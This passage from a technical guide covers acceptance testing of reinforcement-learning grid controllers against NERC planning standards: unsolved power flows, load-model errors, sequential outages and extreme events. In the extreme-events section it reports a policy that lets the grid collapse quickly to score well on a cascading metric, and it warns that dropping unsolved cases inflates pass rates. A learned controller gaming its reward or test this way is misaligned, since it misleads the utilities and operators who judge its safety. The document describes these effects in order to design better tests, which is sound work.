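TPL-001-5.1 has no rule for non-convergence, though a utility's own criteria for instability may include one. If not, the tester can work through these steps, from the cheapest to the most expensive:

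1. **Check the network.** Confirm that the intact case solves and that the outage hasn't cut off any buses. If it has, each part needs its own balance of generation and load.
2. **Change the starting guess.** Try the voltages from before the outage, then 1.0 pu at every bus.
3. **Simplify the controls.** Lock tap changers and switched capacitors, and lift the limits on generators' voltage support. If the case now solves, restore these one at a time and solve again, because the simplified result can't count as a pass.
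4. **Try another solver.** Some methods take smaller correction steps when the mismatch starts to grow.
5. **Run a continuation power flow.** With the line out, reduce the load until the case solves. Then raise the load in small steps towards its true level, starting each solution from the previous one.

A continuation program adds an equation that lets it follow the solution around the point of maximum load, where ordinary Newton-Raphson fails. In the two-line example with one line in service, the program might start at 50 MW and trace the curve until it turns back at 100 MW. If the true load is 90 MW, the tester now has a solution to judge. If it is 120 MW, the model has no settled state at that load.

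This still may not settle the result for the controller. If the power flow has no solution right after the outage, the policy gets no measurements, so it can't act. But some voltage collapses take minutes, as tap changers restore demand that the network can't supply, and a policy that redispatches or sheds load in the first minute might prevent one. The tester should repeat these cases in a simulation that runs through time, with the controller connected.

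| Result of the investigation | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A valid solution that meets the pass condition | Pass |
| A valid solution that breaks a limit | Fail |
| No solution at the true load, and collapse in the time simulation despite the controller | Fail |
| Collapse without the controller, but a settled grid that meets the pass condition with it | Pass |
| No clear answer after every step | Not tested |

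Stability runs can also stop early. In a P1 case, the run counts as a failure if generators lost synchronism before it stopped. If the program stops at the instant a breaker opens, the cause may be numerical, and a shorter time step is worth trying first.

If the run without a controller solves but the run with the policy doesn't, the policy's own switching is the most likely cause. If neither solves, the problem is probably in the grid or its model.

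Dropping unsolved cases inflates the controller's pass rate, because they tend to be the most stressed ones. Suppose that out of 1,000 cases, 960 pass, 10 fail and 30 have no verdict. Leaving out the 30 gives a pass rate of 99.0%, while counting them as failures gives 96.0%. The report should give the number of cases that passed, failed and had no verdict. Since the controller has to pass every case, the utility can't accept it while any case lacks a verdict, unless a fixed rule keeps the controller inactive in those conditions.

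### When the model itself is wrong

A case can solve and still give the wrong answer because some equipment doesn't behave as its model does. Inverter-based plants are one source of error, since their response to a fault depends largely on software settings. More than 45 GW of new inverter-based capacity was added in 2024, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of a NERC report. NERC found that disturbances continued to affect some solar plants, and that large battery and wind plants had trouble staying connected. If a simulated solar plant rides through a fault but the real one drops 300 MW, the policy faces a contingency it wasn't tested on.

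Data centres create the opposite problem, a sudden loss of demand, because their backup systems can switch them to batteries or generators when the grid voltage dips. Data Center Frontier's *Why NERC Now Sees AI Data Centers as Grid Actors* (2026) describes a fault on a 230 kV line during which customers' own controls dropped about 1,500 MW of data-centre load.

Planners' models represent this behaviour poorly. NERC evaluated 33,282 MW of operating data-centre load and found that models could not predict how 25,504 MW of it, about 77%, would respond to a disturbance, according to SAN's news report *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*. This doesn't mean that 77% of the load would disconnect. MRO's *Large loads continue to reshape power grid planning and operations* (2026) adds that utilities have few recordings of large loads during disturbances. Engineers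 therefore have little to check a model against.

Many stability programs represent the three phases with a single value, the positive-sequence voltage, and can therefore miss load that disconnects during a single-phase fault. ERCOT's slides in CIGRE USNC's *NGN Webinar May 21 2025* (2025) report that these faults, the most common kind, cause large drops in electronic load even when the positive-sequence voltage dips only slightly. If one phase falls to 0.6 pu and the other two stay at 1.0 pu, the positive-sequence voltage is about (0.6 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.87 pu. ERCOT suspects that loads drop when the faulted phase falls below roughly 0.7 pu. A model that compares 0.87 pu with that threshold keeps a data centre connected, while the real one may disconnect. This affects P4, P5 and P7, where Table 1 specifies single-phase faults for most events.

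In its May 2026 alert, NERC (2026) tells planners to base their data requirements on at least the PERC1 (Power Electronic Reconnecting and Ceasing) model or an equivalent. PERC1 represents load that stops drawing power and later returns. The alert isn't a mandatory standard, so a tester can't assume that a utility's files already include such a model.

Because of these errors, a policy can learn the wrong response without lowering its pass rate. Suppose a policy learns to shed 200 MW when voltage stays low after a fault. If a 500 MW data centre disconnects at the same moment, the shedding is unnecessary and may push voltage above its upper limit. If the training and test simulators share a load model that omits this disconnection, the policy can still pass every test.

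Shamseldein's study shows how much a single model parameter can matter. With system inertia at about 3.1 seconds, the automatic checks rejected 1.6% of the policy's actions. At 4.1 and 5.2 seconds, they rejected 99.9%, so nearly all the control came from the conventional controller. Shamseldein attributes the higher rejection rate to training on the low-inertia grid. But the training runs varied inertia between 3 and 8 seconds, which includes both values where the policy failed, so covering a range in training evidently didn't guarantee good behaviour within it.

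The tester can repeat the most affected cases with different assumptions. For each fault near a large data centre, one run can keep all of the centre's load connected, another can drop half of it, and a third can drop all of it and then bring it back. The voltage at which the load drops should vary too. Slides from a conference that NERC (2026) held in February include a vendor's range of 0.5 to 0.85 pu for the voltage at which a modelled backup supply stops drawing grid power. Each inverter-based plant near the fault needs similar variants, one in which it stays connected and one in which it trips.

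Steady-state studies must include the version with all load connected, because under note i planners can't rely on customers' equipment to relieve the grid. The other versions check for high voltage and for overreaction by the policy. If the verdict changes between versions, the tester should record which assumption changed it and ask the data centre or plant owner for measured data. Until that data arrives, the utility should treat the case as a fail, since it can't know which version describes its grid.

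## Testing two outages in sequence

Of the two N-1-1 categories, P3 starts with the loss of a generator and P6 with the loss of a line or other transmission equipment. Both mainly test what a learned controller does between the two outages. Often no equipment is overloaded at that point, so a policy that learned only to relieve overloads may do nothing, even if one more failure would black out a city.

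### The procedure

Consider a city with 260 MW of demand. Two local generating units, A and B, run at their full output of 40 MW each. Three identical lines import the other 180 MW, so each carries 60 MW. A line can carry 100 MW continuously or 120 MW for 30 minutes, and its relay trips it above 140 MW. A 60 MW reserve unit, C, is off but can reach full output within 30 minutes. (Losses and voltage are left aside to keep the arithmetic simple.)

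For each first outage, the tester works through five steps:

1. **Remove the first element.** Let protection and other automatic controls respond, then check the result against P1.
2. **Let the controller adjust.** Give it a fixed time, the gap, and only the actions it may use in service. Equipment must stay within the ratings that apply at each moment, and the controller may not shed load.
3. **Save the adjusted grid.** Wait until the gap ends, even if the controller seems to have finished.
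4. **Remove a second element.** Start from the saved state, and repeat this for every possible second element.
5. **Check the result.** Let the automatic controls and the controller respond within the time that the ratings allow, then apply the rule for P3 or P6.

The controller must not receive any information about the second outage before it happens, because it has to choose one adjustment that works whichever element fails next. A planner who has both outages in a file could instead tailor the adjustment to that pair. All second outages that follow a given first outage therefore start from the same saved state. This also saves computing time between the outages, since the controller adjusts once for each first outage instead of once for each of the 47,316 pairs on a network like the 118-bus system.

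Controllers may not shed load during the gap, even though P6 allows load shedding. NERC attaches footnote 9 to the adjustments in both categories, and under that footnote redispatch may not cause any non-consequential load loss. The safest reading is that the P6 allowance begins with the second outage. Until then, the grid has had only one contingency, and P1 doesn't allow shedding except as footnote 12 permits.

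### Losing a generator, then a line

When A fails, the lines make up the missing 40 MW, which raises the import to 220 MW. Each line then carries about 73 MW, so the grid passes P1. If a line fails next, the other two carry 110 MW each. That is above their continuous rating but within their 30-minute rating, so the controller has 30 minutes to reduce the import to 200 MW.

Raising C to 20 MW does this, and the case passes, provided C is obligated to redispatch. Shedding 20 MW of load produces exactly the same line flows, but the case fails because P3 does not allow it. A simulator that scores only line loadings would score the two responses equally.

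The controller can start C during the gap or wait until the line fails. Either choice can pass, but C may need the full 30 minutes to start, so waiting could leave no time for an operator to check the proposal. Starting C early avoids this, but it means running a generator for an outage that probably won't happen. A utility that prefers to wait should run the case with the longest approval time it expects.

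P3 also includes the loss of B after A. The lines then carry about 87 MW each, and the case passes without any action.

### Losing two lines

P6 is harder to pass on this grid. When the first line fails, the other two carry 90 MW each. The grid passes P1 again, and both lines could carry that flow indefinitely. What happens next depends on whether the controller starts C.

| Moment | C stays off | C reaches 60 MW in the gap |
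|---|---|---|
| Intact grid | 60 MW on each of three lines | 60 MW on each of three lines |
| First line lost | 90 MW on each of two | 90 MW on each of two |
| End of the gap | 90 MW on each of two | 60 MW on each of two |
| Second line lost | 180 MW on the last line, which trips | 120 MW on the last line |
| Within 30 minutes | No import | 100 MW after shedding 20 MW |

C has to reach its full 60 MW before the second line fails. At 50 MW, the last line would carry 130 MW. Its relay wouldn't trip, but the flow would exceed the highest rating, so the case would fail. With C at 60 MW, the last line carries 120 MW and the controller has 30 minutes to remove another 20 MW. A, B and C are all at full output by then, so the only option left is to shed 20 MW of load, and P6 permits this. (The case would still fail at ITC Midwest, whose criteria prohibit load loss in P6.)

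A policy that only changes topology can't pass this case on its own, because two identical lines in parallel already share the flow as well as they can. The tester should leave the utility's existing redispatch procedure in place and check that the policy doesn't interfere with it.

The left-hand column shows what happens with a controller that acts only when a line exceeds 95% of its continuous rating. After the first outage, the highest loading is 90%, so the controller does nothing between the outages. The second outage puts 180 MW on the last line, which trips, leaving the city with 80 MW of generation for 260 MW of demand. If operators used to start C after any line outage and the utility dropped that procedure when it installed the controller, the grid is less secure than before, even though the controller never took a harmful action.

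### Why a lower threshold doesn't fix it

A threshold of 85% would catch this case, but not one in which demand is 40 MW lower and the city imports 140 MW. Losing one line then leaves 70 MW on each of the other two, and losing a second puts 140 MW on the last one, which is above its highest rating. The controller therefore has to act at 70% loading. In the P3 case, waiting was acceptable with the three lines at 73% after A failed, so no single threshold on present loading gives the right answer in both cases.

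The loading after the next outage does separate them. The line outage distribution factors described earlier, 0.5 with three lines in service and 1 with two, give a quick estimate:

- After A fails: 73 + 0.5 × 73 = 110 MW, within the 30-minute rating of 120 MW.
- After a line fails: 90 + 1 × 90 = 180 MW, far above it.
- After a line fails on the milder day: 70 + 1 × 70 = 140 MW, also above it.

A controller that activates whenever this estimate exceeds the emergency rating would wait in the first case and start C in the other two. It would also need to check that some permitted action can bring the flow back to 100 MW in time. The estimate can miss some dangerous outages, but it takes little enough computation to run at every step.

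### Thresholds in published agents

Most published topology agents act when a line's present loading reaches a threshold. Van der Sar and colleagues list 26 agents from competitions and research papers, and give the threshold for 24 of them. The thresholds range from 60% to 100% of a line's limit, with a mean of 93% and a median of 95%. For agents on the larger 118-bus network, the median is 98%.

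At the 90% loading in the example, 16 of the 24 would do nothing, apart from following fixed rules such as reconnecting a line when it becomes available. Another four, with a threshold of exactly 90%, would need a slightly higher loading to act. Only four would clearly activate. Once active, many agents look for the action that most reduces the present loading, which may not help with the next outage.

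High thresholds are popular because they do well on the usual benchmarks. Van der Sar and colleagues trained agents to rearrange substations on a 14-bus network with four thresholds. They measured how much of each simulated run the agents survived, with and without an opponent (a program that disconnects lines during the run). The table gives the results for agents trained and tested with the same threshold and in the same setting.

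| Threshold | Share of run survived, no opponent | Share of run survived, with opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 45% | 1.7% |
| 90% | 68% | 3.7% |
| 95% | 87% | 5.7% |
| 99% | 97% | 7.0% |

The highest threshold did best in both settings, though the researchers say one might expect earlier action to help when an opponent is cutting lines. Their explanation is that an agent with a low threshold has to learn when to leave a safe grid alone. They also found that agents with higher thresholds took fewer redundant actions.

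These results are decent evidence against simply lowering the threshold, but much weaker evidence against preparing for the next outage. None of these agents used post-outage loading to decide when to act, and none could start a generator, so acting earlier only gave them more opportunities to rearrange substations. Because every agent in the right-hand column also failed early, we can learn little from those results about how a competent controller should behave after a line is lost.

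Newer agents have kept the same design. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, built a controller that searches through possible sequences of future actions, in the style of the game-playing program AlphaZero. It survived 98.43% of the steps in its 14-bus test. But the search begins only when a line exceeds 98% of its limit, so at 90% loading the controller would not look ahead at all.

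The agent in Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control in Power Grids*, also takes no action until the grid enters what they call a hazardous regime. They define risk as the highest current loading on any line or transformer. Once the agent activates, a neural network predicts the highest loading one step after each possible action, and the agent favours actions with low predictions. In the example, after the first line fails, the network would predict a loading of 90% for doing nothing. That prediction does not account for the next outage, which would load the last line to 180%.

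### Whether agents train for the next outage

According to van der Sar and colleagues, seven of the 26 agents learned partly by imitating an expert program that takes the next outage into account. For each candidate action, the program simulates the loss of each line in a preset list, then selects the action with the best results across those losses. This is close to what P6 requires, at least for line loadings.

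The first of these agents extended an earlier one that had learned from a program without the outage check. Adding the check increased the set of useful actions from 208 to 508, which suggests many actions that help with a second outage don't look best when every line stays in service. The agent's benchmark score rose from 46.89 to 49.12. Its developers also made other improvements, so the outage check may account for only part of the gain.

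The threshold can keep much of this training from having any effect. In the example, six of the seven agents would stay inactive at exactly 90% loading, so they wouldn't use whatever they had learned about the next outage. The seventh, HUGO, has one component that activates at 85%. More training doesn't help the other six, because a rule outside the neural network selects "do nothing" below a fixed threshold, and changing the network's weights doesn't change that rule.

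The label "N-1" can also mislead. Zetto and colleagues tested an "N-1" setting that only shortens the list of actions from 405 to 82. Van der Sar and colleagues describe this kind of reduction as removing arrangements in which part of a split substation would depend on fewer than two lines. This is sensible because losing one line then can't isolate a busbar, but the controller doesn't simulate the loss of a line or check whether the remaining lines could carry the flow. The N-1 list also did worse in training than a longer list of 203 actions, which kept more of the unusual arrangements.

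The reward can also discourage preparation for a second outage. Zetto and colleagues got their best results with a reward of one point for each step in which the grid kept running. With that reward, a policy that leaves the two remaining lines at 90% scores the same as one that starts C, until a second line fails. If second outages are rare in training, training does little to favor starting C. Van der Sar and colleagues note that the benchmark's basic rules correspond to N-0, in which the agent doesn't have to anticipate any outage. Adding an opponent makes training harder but doesn't necessarily reproduce P6. In Dogoulis and Cordy's 118-bus test, the opponent could disconnect up to three lines in a single step, leaving no time to adjust between outages.

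Many agents also return substations to their standard arrangement once the highest loading falls below a set level, which can undo good preparation. Van der Sar and colleagues list this level for nine agents, and it is between 80% and 95% for all of them. Suppose a policy rearranges a substation after the first outage so that the grid can survive a second one, and loadings fall to 60%. Under this rule, the agent would treat the grid as safe and could start to reverse the change. The tester should therefore let the controller run until the end of the gap before saving the state.

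### Why the order matters

Losing A and then a line leaves the same equipment in service as losing the line and then A, but the results can differ because the controller's preparation for the second outage depends on which came first. If A fails first, the controller can reasonably leave C off, and losing a line then puts 110 MW on each of the two remaining lines. If the line fails first, C has to start. When A then fails, C is already supplying 60 MW, so the import is 160 MW and each remaining line carries 80 MW.

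The second order is in neither P3 nor P6, but it is worth testing because real outages can happen that way. The planner may already have studied some of these cases. If the line is out for planned maintenance and the planner has selected that outage for study, losing A counts as a P1 event on the grid without that line. For an unplanned line outage, the utility has to choose its own load-shedding rule. The P3 rule seems the better choice because it is the stricter one and the same equipment ends up out of service.

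The order in which two lines fail can also change the result. It doesn't in the example because the lines are identical. On a real network, the first outage determines which substations a topology policy rearranges, so the grid's configuration at the second outage depends on which line failed first. A policy might prepare well for the loss of line 2 after line 1 and badly for the reverse, so the tester should run both orders.

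### How long operators have

In the P3 case, the time limit in note e sets a deadline of 30 minutes after the line fails. In the P6 case, it sets no deadline for starting C, because the two remaining lines carry 90 MW and can do so indefinitely. A steady-state study doesn't model start-up time either, so it would accept C at 60 MW whether the unit took ten minutes or ten hours to start.

The standards for real-time operation are more demanding at this point. Operators carry out a Real-time Assessment, which covers both existing conditions and potential conditions after a contingency, according to a 2014 draft of NERC's *Standard TOP-001-3* written while NERC was revising the term. NERC's *FAC-011-4* sets out how reliability coordinators decide whether the grid has exceeded an operating limit. Before any further outage, flows should be within normal ratings. Operators may use emergency ratings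 if system adjustments can bring flows back within normal ratings in time, much as in note e. The same approach applies to voltage, with emergency limits that operators can use for a specified time.

The framework also covers the next outage. NERC's *System Operating Limit Definition and Exceedance Clarification* (2021) explains that the flow after a single contingency must be within the applicable emergency rating and never above the highest emergency rating. The table applies these limits to the example.

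| State | Highest flow now | Highest flow after losing another line | Planning check (P1) | Operating check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lost | 73 MW | 110 MW | Pass | Within limits |
| One line lost, C off | 90 MW | 180 MW | Pass | Limit exceeded |
| One line lost, C at 60 MW | 60 MW | 120 MW | Pass | Within limits |

In the middle row, a planner would record a pass for P1, but an operator would already have a problem to fix, even though no line is overloaded. The controller with a 95% threshold would leave that problem in place until something changed. Adding the operating check at the end of the gap is therefore useful, because it can reveal a P6 failure before the tester simulates any second outage in full.

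How quickly operators must restore N-1 security depends on the limit. NERC's *TOP-001-6* aims to ensure "prompt action" to prevent or mitigate instability, uncontrolled separation and cascading. NERC's glossary allows violations of an Interconnection Reliability Operating Limit, a limit whose violation could cause those failures, to last at most 30 minutes. For other limits, the time depends more on the equipment ratings and the operator's own plans. Thirty minutes is a sensible default for the gap between the two outages, but a utility whose procedures require a faster response should use its own figure.

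A training simulator's time limits can differ from the utility's. Van der Sar and colleagues report that Grid2Op, by default, disconnects a line that stays above 100% of its limit for more than three five-minute steps, and disconnects it immediately above 150%. In the P6 case, the last line can carry 120 MW for 30 minutes, but Grid2Op would disconnect it well before then if its limit were set to 100 MW. A policy trained with these settings might shed load sooner than it needs to. By default, an agent can also change only one substation per step, so it can make about six changes in a 30-minute gap. The tester should set these values to match the utility's equipment and procedures.

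### When the second outage comes early

NERC doesn't specify a minimum time between the two outages in P3 or P6. If the second element fails "prior to System adjustments", the case is an extreme event with no pass mark. The controller's speed can therefore affect whether the case has a pass mark.

Suppose that the second line fails ten minutes after the first, while C is still starting. No adjustment has taken effect, so this is the extreme event. Now replace C with a 60 MW battery that a learned policy can discharge within a second. The import is down to 120 MW long before the second line fails, and the same pair of outages looks like P6. With the battery, even two failures five seconds apart could count as P6. (A battery runs down, so the tester would also have to check that another source replaces it in time.)

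Even that classification is debatable. If the policy acts by itself, the tester could treat the battery's response as part of the automatic controls that NERC requires planners to simulate for the first outage. On that reading, no system adjustment happens before the second line fails, so the case is still an extreme event.

A slow controller creates the opposite problem. If a policy needs 45 minutes to adjust the grid, its developer could argue that a second outage after 30 minutes came before the adjustment was complete. The failure would then move to a category that has no pass mark.

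The tester can prevent both problems by setting the gap in advance and using the same one for every controller. If the gap is set at 30 minutes, a second outage then is a P3 or P6 case, whether or not the controller has finished. Runs with shorter gaps, such as ten minutes, one minute and zero, are grouped with the extreme events. The shortest gap that the grid survives is worth reporting, because it shows the benefit of a fast controller without changing the pass rule. In the example, that shortest gap could be as long as 30 minutes with C but only about a second with the battery.

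Fast load shedding can also help when the second outage comes early. With C still off, the last line carries 180 MW. To keep the line in service, a policy would have to shed at least 40 MW before the relay operates. Shedding 60 MW would bring the line within its 30-minute rating, but the policy would still have to reduce the flow by another 20 MW within those 30 minutes. Once C reaches 60 MW, operators can reconnect 40 MW of customers, which leaves 20 MW without supply, as in the P6 case.

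The timing of the shedding matters as well as the amount. If the policy sheds the same 60 MW immediately after the first line fails, the last line also carries 120 MW after the second failure. But the policy fails P1, because it cut off customers after a single outage that overloaded nothing.

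## Using extreme events, which have no pass mark

Table 1 of TPL-001-5.1 ends with about two dozen extreme events, including two outages with no time to adjust in between. Planners must study the more severe ones, but NERC sets no level of performance for them, so a learned controller can't pass or fail them as it can a P1 case. A tester can still use them to test whether the controller would make a disaster smaller or larger.

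### The events

| Group | Extreme events | Nearest planning event |
|---|---|---|
| Two losses before adjustment | Any two generators, lines, transformers, shunt devices or direct-current poles | P3 and P6, which allow adjustments in between |
| Shared route | All circuits on a tower line that carries three or more, or all lines on one right-of-way (strip of land) | P7, with two circuits |
| Whole site | One voltage level of a substation plus its transformers, every unit at a power station, or a major load centre | None |
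| Severe fault | A three-phase fault with a stuck breaker or failed protection, or inside a breaker | P4, P5 and P2, mostly with single-phase faults |
| Wide area | Two power stations lost through a gas pipeline failure, loss of cooling water, wildfire, severe weather, cyber attack or similar cause | None |

Many extreme events are more severe versions of planning events. The earlier example, which combined a stuck breaker with a fault that blocked all of a generator's output, was an extreme event because the fault in P4 is single-phase.

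The wide-area entries list causes rather than equipment, so the tester has to turn each one into a scenario. For a wildfire, this means choosing which lines trip, in what order and at what intervals. A planner can remove all the lines at once, but a controller that acts every five minutes may respond to the first loss before the last one happens. After a pipeline failure, gas left in the pipe may keep power stations running for a while, which gives a redispatch policy time to act.

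Losing a substation also removes the measurements the policy receives from it, so the tester should remove those inputs too. A cyber attack is harder to represent because the attacker might target the controller itself. The earlier tests of stale data and wrong actions cover part of this, but an attacker can choose false measurements that do more harm than stale ones.

### What planners have to do

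NERC requires planners to list the extreme events they expect to have more severe effects, keep their reasons on file, and simulate the events. If a simulation shows cascading, they must evaluate possible actions to make the event less likely or reduce its consequences, but they don't have to carry any out. For example, a planner who finds that losing one substation would set off a cascade could consider building a second, decide it costs too much, and still comply.

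Only cascading triggers this duty, so the planner has nothing further to evaluate if an event directly disconnects 2,000 MW of customers without cascading. The limits on loadings, voltages and load loss apply only to planning events. The table's two general instructions for extreme events are to simulate everything that protection and automatic controls would disconnect, and to assume normal fault clearing unless otherwise specified for the event.

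A learned controller could be one of the actions that a planner evaluates. This role would be less demanding than being part of a corrective action plan, because the grid would still meet its requirements if operators switched the controller off.

### Comparing results with and without the controller

The three runs described earlier, with no controller, existing control and the learned controller, also work for extreme events. Instead of giving each run a pass or fail, the tester records how bad the outcome was:

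- **Load lost:** all customers without supply at the end of the run, whether the event, a relay or the controller disconnected them.
- **Spread:** the lines, transformers and generators that protection tripped after the initial event. Equipment that the controller opened on purpose gets a separate count.
- **Islands:** the number of separate parts the grid split into, and how much load each one still supplies.

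Load lost should decide the comparison, because the other measures can mislead. Peter and Korkali (2024), in *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that a policy trained to minimise cascading failures would often let one catastrophic failure bring down the grid quickly, which kept failures from accumulating only because no working grid was left. Counting islands can mislead because deliberately splitting a grid can stop a cascade, and two islands with every customer supplied are better than one connected grid with half the customers cut off.

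Adding the measures together requires deciding how much lost load one line outage is equivalent to, and researchers' choices differ greatly. Zhou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph Improved by Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy that disconnects lines to stop a cascade. Their reward deducts 100 × (1 − e^(−0.01)), or about 0.995 points, for one new line outage, almost as much as the 1 point it deducts for losing all the remaining load in a single step.

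A similar project, *Adaptive Line Switching for Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems via Graph Reinforcement Learning* (Sami, Biswas and Naeini, 2026), divided the penalty for a line outage by the number of lines, so on a network with 186 lines, one outage counts as much as losing about 0.5% of the load. As with planning events, a reward that works for training shouldn't become the acceptance rule.

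A simpler rule is that the load lost in each event must be no higher with the learned controller than with existing control. Existing control is the right baseline because it is what the learned controller would replace. The run with no controller is still useful because it shows whether either of them reduces the load lost.

A policy that does nothing after a double outage can satisfy this rule wherever existing control also does nothing. This is acceptable if the utility wants the controller only for everyday congestion, but then the developer can't claim the controller helps in a disaster.

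### When a controller helps on average but harms in a few events

Suppose a test has 200 extreme events, and existing control loses an average of 800 MW per event. The learned controller loses 250 MW less in 190 of them and 750 MW more in the other ten. Its average loss is 600 MW, a quarter lower, but it fails the rule.

There is a reasonable case for accepting this controller. Existing relays and procedures also do harm in some events, and nobody removes them for that reason. A rule that allows no harm would probably reject every controller that acts, since almost any action is wrong in some disaster. By rejecting this controller, the utility would also give up the savings in the 190 events.

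However, the average treats all 200 events as equally likely, which they aren't. Planners put them on the list because they are severe, and Table 1 doesn't include their frequencies. If the controller saves 250 MW of load when a right-of-way is lost but sheds an extra 750 MW when a substation is lost, it is worthwhile only if the first event is more than three times as frequent. Few utilities have lost enough substations to estimate that ratio. An average can also hide a change from a local blackout to a cascade that reaches neighbouring utilities, which did not agree to take on that risk.

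A workable compromise is to set two absolute conditions and use the average only for controllers that meet both:

- If an event doesn't cascade under existing control, it must not cascade with the learned controller.
- In no event may the learned controller lose more load than existing control by more than a margin fixed in advance, such as 100 MW.

The controller in the example breaks the second condition ten times, so the utility should not install it as it stands. Engineers can look for what the ten events have in common. If all of them involve the loss of a substation, a fixed rule could disable the policy whenever a whole substation's measurements disappear. The rule would reduce the savings, and the tester would have to repeat all 200 events. If the ten events have nothing obvious in common, rejecting the controller is safer, because it could well break the condition in events outside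 the test too.

Chance can also make a controller look harmful. In the simulator that Zhou and colleagues used, the probability that a line trips rises linearly from zero at 100% of its limit to one at 150%, so a line at 120% trips 40% of the time. Two runs of the same event can therefore end very differently, even with the same controller. When a simulator includes random trips like these, the tester should run each event many times under each form of control and compare both the averages and the worst runs. The margin must then apply to a stated statistic, such as the average of the worst 5% of runs.

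### Why many simulators stop when the grid splits

A power flow program usually uses one generator as a reference and adjusts its output to cover any difference between total generation and total demand. If the network splits, each island needs its own reference and its own balance, and a program written for one connected network may provide neither. Many training environments end the run when the network splits. Zhao, Chen and Jin (2022) reported in *Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Power Grids* that most grid simulators and reinforcement-learning interfaces could not represent a large blackout or a divided network.

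Stopping there hides how much load would have been lost after the split. For example, an outage might split a grid into two islands, one with 900 MW of demand and enough generation to serve it, and the other with 100 MW of demand and 40 MW of generation. The loss could be as small as 60 MW. If a bad action by the policy then blacked out the large island too, the loss would be at least 960 MW. A simulator that stops at the split records the same failure in both cases, so it can't be used to apply the comparative rule. A policy trained in it also gets no training in limiting the damage after a split.

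This affects ordinary planning events too, because losing a single line can split some networks, including the 39-bus one described earlier. A simulator that ends the run when the network splits can record a failure in a P1 case where the only load loss is consequential and Table 1 allows a pass.

Zhao and colleagues modified Grid2Op so that a run could continue after a split. They disconnected several lines on a 14-bus network and let a trained agent control what was left for up to 100 steps. In the test, the agent survived 99 steps every time. Yet on average the grid had about six islands and ten broken lines, and the score for unsupplied load was 0.18, which presumably means 18% of demand. A survival score would have rated these runs as near perfect. (The agents didn't settle on an optimal policy, and these results have no comparison without an agent, so they say more about the simulator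 than about the controller.)

Zhou and colleagues' simulator handles islands explicitly. After each outage, it works through the following steps:

1. Remove any island that has no generators or no load.
2. In each remaining island, raise or lower generation to match demand as closely as possible.
3. If there is still too much generation, reduce every generator in proportion to its capacity. If there is too little, shed load proportionally.
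4. Solve the power flow, let the policy act, and rebalance any new islands.
5. Trip overloaded lines at random, with the probabilities described above, and repeat until no line is overloaded.

If the power flow doesn't converge, the simulator records a system failure and ends the run. A tester would have to investigate those cases as described earlier.

The loop also assumes that each island survives the split. But frequency in an island short of generation can fall within seconds, and its generators may trip before anyone rebalances it. The tester should check the most important splits in a stability simulation that includes the utility's load-shedding relays.

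### The 2024 dual-policy study and newer work

Peter and Korkali described their study as the first, to their knowledge, to analyse reinforcement-learning agents through contingency screening. They used a 14-bus network in Grid2Op with 20 lines and raised demand by 25%. Their agent has two neural-network policies. A "general" policy acts while every line is below a loading threshold, and a "critical" policy takes over when any line exceeds it. The reward favours doing nothing, surviving longer and keeping lines below the threshold.

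Each run started with one to five lines out, and an opponent then disconnected more lines at every step. The researchers defined their averages over every possible combination of initial outages. The scores below appear to be the average number of time steps survived, out of about 100.

| Lines out at the start | Combinations | With the agent | Without the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 95.10 | 70.20 |
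| 2 | 190 | 98.97 | 37.45 |
| 3 | 1,140 | 99.05 | 15.28 |
| 4 | 4,845 | 99.13 | 4.56 |
| 5 | 15,504 | 99.11 | 0.93 |

The gap is very large, but oddly, the agent does slightly better with five lines missing, a quarter of the network, than with one. Peter and Korkali credit its ability to adjust to the initial outages, which would explain steady scores but not rising ones. The agent may have reconnected the lines, which a simulator may allow even if the scenario is a storm that has brought them down. In an acceptance test, failed lines should stay locked out for as long as a repair would take.

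The opponent is also hard to interpret. According to the published formula, it disconnects every heavily loaded line, or every line if none is heavily loaded. Disconnecting every line would black out the grid immediately, so the opponent in the experiment was presumably milder.

Even taken at face value, the scores aren't enough to apply the comparative rule. Peter and Korkali note that without the agent the grid often failed in a single step, because overloads left the power flow unsolvable. Such a run might represent a total blackout, a smaller loss or a numerical problem. The comparison also leaves out existing grid controls, so it shows only that the agent did better than taking no action while an opponent attacked the grid.

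In a newer study, Zhou and colleagues tested line disconnection on 14-bus and 118-bus networks while varying load, generation and the initial outages. They started training from a policy equivalent to doing nothing and added a small penalty for every action, so that the agent would disconnect a line only when this seemed to reduce the risk. This design suits a rule against making matters worse, though it doesn't guarantee compliance. They found that disconnecting lines could reduce cascading risk, and that a small subset of lines accounted for most of the useful actions.

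They also cite records of real cascades in which successive groups of outages typically came 10 to 20 minutes apart. A controller with five-minute steps could therefore act two to four times between groups, but it would be too slow to respond to a voltage or stability collapse.

Sami and colleagues come closest to the comparison proposed here. They simulated cascades that began with at least two line outages on 39-bus, 57-bus and 118-bus networks. They ran the same scenarios with no intervention, random switching, a rule of thumb and several learned policies, and measured cascade size, load loss and the number of islands. They report that policies with information about the network's layout reduced all three.

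Their simulator uses the linear DC approximation, partly to avoid runs that don't converge, so it can't show a voltage collapse. It also trips only the most overloaded line at each step. A utility would need to repeat the worst events with a full AC model. It would also need separate results for each event, because switching could reduce cascades on average and still make a few of them worse.

### Extreme heat and cold

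TPL-001's extreme events include severe weather as a possible cause of losing two power stations. A separate NERC standard, *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements for Extreme Temperature Events* (TPL-008-1), treats heat and cold as operating conditions. Planners model the grid during a heatwave or cold spell, then apply ordinary contingencies to it. TPL-001 still covers hurricanes, tornadoes and wildfires.

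TPL-008-1 followed FERC's Order No. 896 of June 2023, which called for planning cases based on past extreme weather or forecasts, and for corrective plans where the grid falls short (FERC, 2025). FERC's *Summaries February 2025 Commission Meeting* (2025) records the standard's approval.

The standard divides North America into 20 zones. In each zone, planning coordinators agree on one heat event and one cold event from at least 40 years of temperature data. Each event must be among the 20 most extreme by the three-day average of daily highs or lows across the zone. The planners then build a benchmark case for each event, adjusting load, generation, transmission and transfers for the temperature. They also build a sensitivity case for each event, changing at least one assumption about generation, load or transfers.

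TPL-008-1 has its own contingency table, with only P0, P1 and P7. For P1 and P7 it covers equipment at 200 kV and above. The response to a problem depends on the category and the case:

| Category | Benchmark cases | Sensitivity cases |
|---|---|---|
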